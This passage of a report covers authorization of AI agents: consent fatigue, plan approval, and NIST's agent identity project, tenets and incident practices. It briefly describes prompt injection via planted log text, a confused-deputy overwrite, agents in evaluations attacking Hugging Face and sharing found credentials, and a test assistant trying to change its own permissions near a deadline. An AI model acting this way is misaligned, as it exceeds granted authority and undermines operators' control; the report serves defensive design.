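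The evidence on users' habits supports the same conclusion, though most of it is thin. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users of AI agents reported that they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* traces 105 of the 290 reports it examined partly to failures of user review. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. It notes that without automatic approval, users can face hundreds of prompts in one session. Consent fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading after too many requests, therefore looks like a reasonable response to a badly designed task.

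People who approve every action automatically can still be paying attention. According to usage data in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code switched on automatic approval more often than others, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have moved from judging each step to watching the work. Watching can be enough when a developer can restore a program from an earlier copy, but not for a payment or a disclosure, which is complete before anyone can interrupt.

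A company also shouldn't treat a long series of approvals as consent to a wider permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Its participants had seen agents do more than they were asked to while staying within their permissions.

### Approving the plan instead

One way to reduce consent fatigue is to ask for approval once, before the work starts. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes ACE, a research system that replaces step-by-step prompts with a single decision on an abstract plan. The coding agent Devin asks for approval twice, first for its plan and again when it submits the finished changes.

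For Tuesday's release, Dana could approve this plan: rehearse version 2.4.1 in staging, deploy it to production under ticket CHG-118, watch the error rate for twenty minutes, and restore the previous version if the rate exceeds 2 percent. She would read four steps carefully instead of clicking through forty prompts, and would see how the steps fit together, which the individual prompts don't show.

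The plan restricts the agent only if an enforcement point blocks actions that depart from it. Otherwise, Dana has approved only a description of what the agent intends to do. CaMeL's program is an enforceable plan. The plan also needs exact values or a rule for finding them, because an abstract step such as "notify the affected customers" does not specify who receives what.

A plan made in advance also depends on somebody foreseeing what the work will require. If the rehearsal fails because of a missing configuration file, the agent has to ask for an addition. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6 percent of policy changes were expansions that needed approval. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 changes a day would ask 12 times, which one person could review carefully. A hundred such agents would ask 1,200 times a day, and people would go back to clicking "Allow" without careful review.

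The agent could ask for permission less often by asking only about actions that are hard to reverse. It could then fetch the missing file for staging without asking, but it would need Dana's approval before changing the format of the production database or sending a customer's records to a supplier. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action.

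## How NIST's agent identity project approaches the problem

Dana's company has to combine a policy language, a source of certificates, several kinds of token and a lot of its own code to run the release agent under her rules. None of the standards covers how to fit them together. NIST, a US government agency that develops standards and guidelines, started working on this problem in 2026. The work is led by its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products with companies, universities and other agencies, and publishes what it learns.

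NIST does not regulate companies, so Dana's employer can follow the guidance, adapt it or ignore it, though a customer could demand compliance in a contract. In the project's concept paper, Booth and colleagues also leave each organisation to assess its own risks before it adopts anything. Copying NIST's example system would therefore not show that the release agent is safe in Dana's company.

### The concept paper of February 2026

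Booth and colleagues took comments from 5 February to 2 April. They had not yet committed NIST to building anything, and the replies were to help determine whether a demonstration was the right response at all. They proposed five areas of interest:

| Area | What the project would explore | Release example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | How to tell agents from people, and how to manage the range from approved to fully autonomous actions | The release agent's own identifier |
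| Authorization | How to grant rights to agents and decide requests by the agent's identity | Dana's three permissions |
| Access delegation | How to link an agent to a particular user, so that somebody answers for it | The link from the agent to Dana |
| Logging and transparency | How to link each action to the agent and make the results visible | The record of a deployment |
| Tracking data flows | How to record where prompts and input data came from, for use in policy decisions | The log entry that led to build 512 |

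The last area, recording where data came from, is the most ambitious. The first four let a company establish who asked for build 512 and whether the agent was allowed to deploy it. If the idea for that deployment came from a sentence in a log, a policy could treat it differently only if the data's origin had been recorded.

The candidate standards are MCP, OAuth with its extensions, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and SPIRE, SCIM, and NGAC. Only NGAC represents the access policy itself. The others connect agents to tools or deal with identities, accounts and tokens. Cedar and AuthZEN are not on the list, though Booth and colleagues invited suggestions. The project would also apply NIST's guidelines on zero trust, digital identity and token protection.

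NIST proposes three use cases, all inside an organisation. In the first, agents help staff with everyday tasks such as managing calendars and assessing policy documents. In the second, they analyse security information and recommend or take action, which carries more risk because the data is sensitive. The third is software development and deployment, which is the release agent's job.

Booth and colleagues put off work on external agents from untrusted sources, and left public-facing and personal agents for possible later work. They also excluded models used on their own and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents for a model to use in its answer. Excluding retrieval leaves a gap, because a system that only retrieves documents can still link a customer's name to her payments. They raise the same problem for agents when they ask how to judge the sensitivity of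 data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the combined answer.

The paper's first pages consist mostly of such questions. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are unpredictable, and whether policies can change when an agent gains new tools. They ask how to handle authority exercised "on behalf of" someone, and how to bind an agent's identity to a human's when a person has to approve an action. They also ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. An agent's stated intent would have limited value as evidence, because an agent misled by planted text will sincerely report the wrong intent.

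NIST's concept paper mentions revocation only briefly, in a question about managing agents' keys and in its description of SCIM as a way to revoke identities. Both would end the release agent's identity or credential rather than a single permission. Attribit ID's *The NIST NCCoE Concept Paper* calls revocation the missing stage and argues that just-in-time access is only an intention without an explicit step to remove an agent's access. The criticism is fair, though a little severe given that NIST's paper mainly asks for advice.

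### The comments, and five poor practices

About 650 replies arrived by email, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The article reports a conference talk by Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme. He said the NCCoE asked for so much advice because standards are normally much more mature when it starts this kind of work. An early decision to look at consumers' agents as well widened the scope of the concept paper.

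NIST published a first blog post on 27 August, based on the comments and on conversations with people who build and use agents. It describes five poor practices. The remedies differ in how far they rest on existing standards:

| Practice | Remedies NIST names | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a person's credentials with an agent | A separate identity for each agent, using SPIFFE and OAuth, with WIMSE and the Identity Assertion grant to follow | Consumers' agents, which a business may be unable to tell from people |
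| Static, long-lived credentials | Short-lived tokens restricted to one audience, and DPoP to tie them to a key | The standards still have to evolve for agents |
| Broad access | Rich Authorization Requests, Transaction Tokens and AuthZEN | Broad roles often survive a move to modern systems |
| Running an agent under a local user account | A hardened program around the model, or a sandbox that limits what it can reach | No agreed way to deploy agents |
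| Relying on human approval | Plans that a person approves in advance | There may be no standards for this |

Suppose Dana starts the release agent on her laptop under her own account. The agent can then open any file she can, including files that contain access keys, and its commands look like hers. NIST adds that local agents make a central register hard to maintain. The company can reduce the problem by having its deployment service accept only certificates issued on the release machines, but this doesn't protect the other systems Dana can reach from her laptop.

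NIST also describes how a request for human input can undo the separation between a person and an agent. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user for more information during a task. This is useful for a question such as "which version?", but if the user is asked for a password and supplies it, the agent could log in as the user. The MCP specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, but that won't stop a malicious server or a careless developer, so the program that displays the question also needs to check for such requests.

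The August post has no section on revocation, and for stolen credentials it mainly recommends making them expire sooner. It mentions neither NGAC nor SCIM. This may be only because the post covers bad habits rather than a complete design, but it doesn't show what part the two standards will play in the project. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, presumably the finished version of a draft that the August post recommends.

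The NCCoE later used a new resource hub to publish a summary of the comments. According to the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NCCoE now reviews feedback continuously instead of setting a deadline.

### Why "AI" became "SI"

The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". A September 2026 executive order required federal agencies to use the term, and NIST now uses it in place of "AI", as Biometric Update reports. The concept paper keeps its original title, so anyone looking for the project's documents should search for both terms.

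The new term refers to the same kind of system. The project page defines SI agents as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals, which is almost the same wording the concept paper used for AI agents in February. Elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means an intellect far beyond any human's, but by NIST's current usage the release agent is an SI agent even if it runs on a small, cheap model.

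### The ten design tenets

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles for enterprise and consumer agents. Booth wrote it with Bill Fisher, Ryan Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Biometric Update describes the principles by theme rather than one by one. Each agent should have an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the stakes rise. The agent's permissions should stay separate from its decisions about what to try. A tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter should show its actions.

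Organisations are meant to apply the tenets according to risk, based on an agent's transactions, its environment, and the data, tools and skills it can use. For Dana's company, that could mean strict checks on production and lighter ones on staging.

According to NIST, "guardrails alone are insufficient". The consultancy IDMWORKS cites NIST research from January 2025 in which new attack strategies against agents succeeded 81 percent of the time in red-team exercises, where testers act as attackers. The figure is too old to describe current models, but it supports keeping access decisions outside the model.

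The tenets are also meant to work together. According to Biometric Update, stopping a confused deputy takes delegation, least privilege, separation of policy from the agent, and deterministic access decisions. In the case of the contractor who had the release agent overwrite its own release record, a delegation record would identify him as the source of the request, but a server that checked only the agent's rights would still allow the overwrite. Least privilege would deny the agent access to the release record for this task. Separating policy from the agent and making access decisions deterministic would keep that limit in force however persuasively the contractor worded his request.

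Build 512 is a harder case. Biometric Update describes prompt injection as untrusted input that tricks an agent into expanding its own reach. The planted sentence did not expand the agent's reach, so least privilege would have prevented the deployment only if somebody had narrowed the staging permission to the build Dana wanted. Tracking data flows, the fifth area in the concept paper, would help, but it appears in neither the August post nor Biometric Update's account of the tenets.

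### NIST's guidance and Dana's grant

The August post and the tenets, as Biometric Update describes them, touch on every field of Dana's grant, but they leave the values to the company. Current standards are weaker on some fields than on others:

| Field | What NIST asks for | What the company must decide | Weak point in current standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantor | An agent traceable to whoever launched it | Who may grant which permissions | OAuth doesn't require a token to identify the grant behind it |
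| Subject | A separate identity for the agent | Whether to grant to a role, a configuration or an instance | SCIM's record for agents is a draft with no field for the model or tools |
| Action and resource | Minimal access | Which actions, on which services | Each service defines its own detailed fields |
| Condition | Human involvement when the stakes rise | Office hours, tests, tickets, and which stakes are high | There may be no standard for when to ask a person |
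| Period | Temporary access | The dates, and how long each token lasts | Few problems, since tokens have a standard expiry field |
| Right to delegate | Authority that narrows as it passes on | Which agents may receive it | No general method can compare two detailed permissions |
| Way of ending | Revocable access | Who may revoke, how fast, and what happens to unfinished work | Token exchange doesn't tie a new token to its source |

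The first row does not distinguish launching an agent from giving it authority, which matters to an investigator. If a scheduling program starts instance 17 at 10:58, the launch record identifies that program and the engineer who set it up, while the record of the permission to deploy identifies Dana. The company needs both records because the engineer may have left the company while Dana's grant is still valid, or the reverse.

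NIST is right to leave most of the third column open, since it can't know how long a payments release takes or who is on call. But it could say more about ending access without dictating the values. For example, it could ask each organisation to set a maximum delay between revocation and the last successful call, and to test whether its services meet that limit. An auditor could then measure whether access is revocable.

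NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and the project is meant to close that gap. Its final product will be a practice guide in NIST's SP 1800 series, with architectures, build details and lessons from the laboratory. To build a working example, the NCCoE has to decide details that a list of principles can omit, such as which server records that one token came from another. If it publishes those decisions and the failures it met, the guide could be more useful to Dana's company than a longer list of principles.

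The guide may be some way off. According to the project page, the NCCoE is still soliciting comments to inform its planning, which includes drafting a project description. In the meantime, it intends to publish its results in stages, as it did in an earlier project on mobile driving licences, and will use the tenets to guide its demonstrations.

### NIST's other work on agents

The identity project is one of several at NIST that deal with agents. On 17 February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. IDMWORKS describes its three aims as industry-led standards with US leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols, and research on how to identify and authenticate agents. The centre had separately asked the public about securing agents. OpenID Foundation (2026), which reports shared logins and four-month tokens, is a response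 to that request, not to the NCCoE.

NIST also publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, and adapts it to particular kinds of system through documents called overlays. The catalogue includes controls for least privilege, separation of duties and account management. An overlay for agents could make these concrete, for instance by requiring that no agent approve its own changes. According to Attribit ID, NIST had not published such an overlay by March 2026.

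On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, but companies that deploy agents can use them too. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists the practices that bear on authority, including least privilege, network access limited to an approved list, and ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly. The agencies tell designers to expect that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes.

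A recent attack supports that expectation. During cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, found working credentials and shared access information. Tying credentials to a key on one machine would stop many copied credentials from working, but it would not stop an agent that gains control of that machine.

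The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. An action counts as instructed if the instruction came from the operator or from an attacker, including one who used prompt injection. Build 512 would therefore not be a control incident, although it might be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Vivek Vuppala's test assistant tried to change permissions without any such instruction because a deadline was near, so its attempt would probably count as a near miss.

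This distinction helps an investigator choose a lasting remedy, since planted text and an agent's own initiative have different causes. In the first few minutes, Dana can't tell from the deployment alone which she is facing, so she should suspend the agent's authority in either case.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that these practices omit identity, OAuth grants and tokens from the layers to be monitored. He co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the omission would matter. Responders who watched only machines and networks might end the agent's process and overlook a refresh token that lets another process continue under the same authority.

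### Extending old standards or writing new ones

Galluzzo reported that commenters were divided over whether standards for agents should be evolutionary or revolutionary, and that more of them favoured the evolutionary approach. This is weak evidence that the approach is right, because NIST asked in its concept paper how to apply existing standards, which probably attracted people who already work with them.

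Aegis Labs (2026) argued in a submission of 22 March that identity management designed for people and service accounts doesn't extend cleanly to agents, which need a third class of identity with its own model of authorization. The submission condenses the group's own specifications, so it is also an argument for adopting them. 1Password, which sells password and access management, wants authorization that adapts in real time as an agent's behaviour changes. That doesn't necessarily require a new standard, because an NGAC obligation or a security signal can already withdraw access after a given event.

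The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, set out to extend its catalogue of identity risks to agents and found that it needed a separate one. The separate catalogue is useful, but it doesn't show that agents need separate protocols. Two of the risks it describes, orphaned identities and dormant credentials, are familiar from service accounts. Another, "identity drift", occurs when an agent's abilities change while its permissions stay the same, as when somebody replaces the release agent's model. A company can respond to that by making the role lapse.

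Several commenters take a position between the two camps. SpruceID (2026) calls the combination of identity and capabilities the missing layer for agents. It asked NIST to compare OAuth delegation with models in which an agent holds credentials that state what it may do. It also wants authorization policies to be signed documents that different systems can verify independently. The agent could then carry Dana's grant to the ticket company. However, a service that verifies the grant without contacting anyone may not learn that Dana has revoked it.

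In another submission, *Re*, astral100 considers the concept paper's standards well suited to enterprises, but asks NIST to add decentralized identifiers (a format standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium) and the AT Protocol (as a working example of agent identity on open networks). These additions would cover open networks and leave the standards used inside companies in place.

NIST agrees that agents create new problems, but expects the solutions to build on identity specialists' long-established practices. It says existing standards "will need to evolve", and the NCCoE plans to share what it learns with the bodies that write them. The OpenID Foundation group's evidence supports this approach. The group describes a mismatch between the detailed control people expect and what organisations have deployed, and a new protocol would not help a company that hasn't yet deployed the existing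 ones.

For the release agent's work inside the company, NIST has the better argument. Existing standards and policy languages can express most of Dana's grant. They mainly lack links between records, such as a token's link to its grant, and a new claim or field could supply many of these. A separate system for agents would force the company to change every service the agent uses, and staff who use those services would still need the old system.

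A reader commenting on NIST's August post objected that permissions control what an agent can access, but not what it does with that access. Neither camp answers this objection. A new class of identity would have the same limit. It would record more precisely which agent deployed build 512, but it would not prevent the deployment.

The case for something new is stronger when agents work across organisations. In another comment, a representative of Hushmesh, a company working on such a design, argues that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the organisation that runs it, including those of its administrators, infrastructure and key management. When the ticket company accepts a token from Dana's employer, it relies on all of these but can't inspect them. If the agent then calls a third company, that company relies on both the employer and the ticket company. Hushmesh wants cryptographic links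 that would let each company verify these dependencies. The problem is real, although Hushmesh has an obvious interest in promoting its solution, and a signature can't prove that an administrator is honest.

The NCCoE's first use cases are inside single organisations, where one employer can control both the agents and the services they use. Its early results will therefore provide little evidence about the setting where the argument for new standards is strongest. The planned consumer demonstrations may provide more, because a shop has almost no control over how a customer's agent gets its identity.
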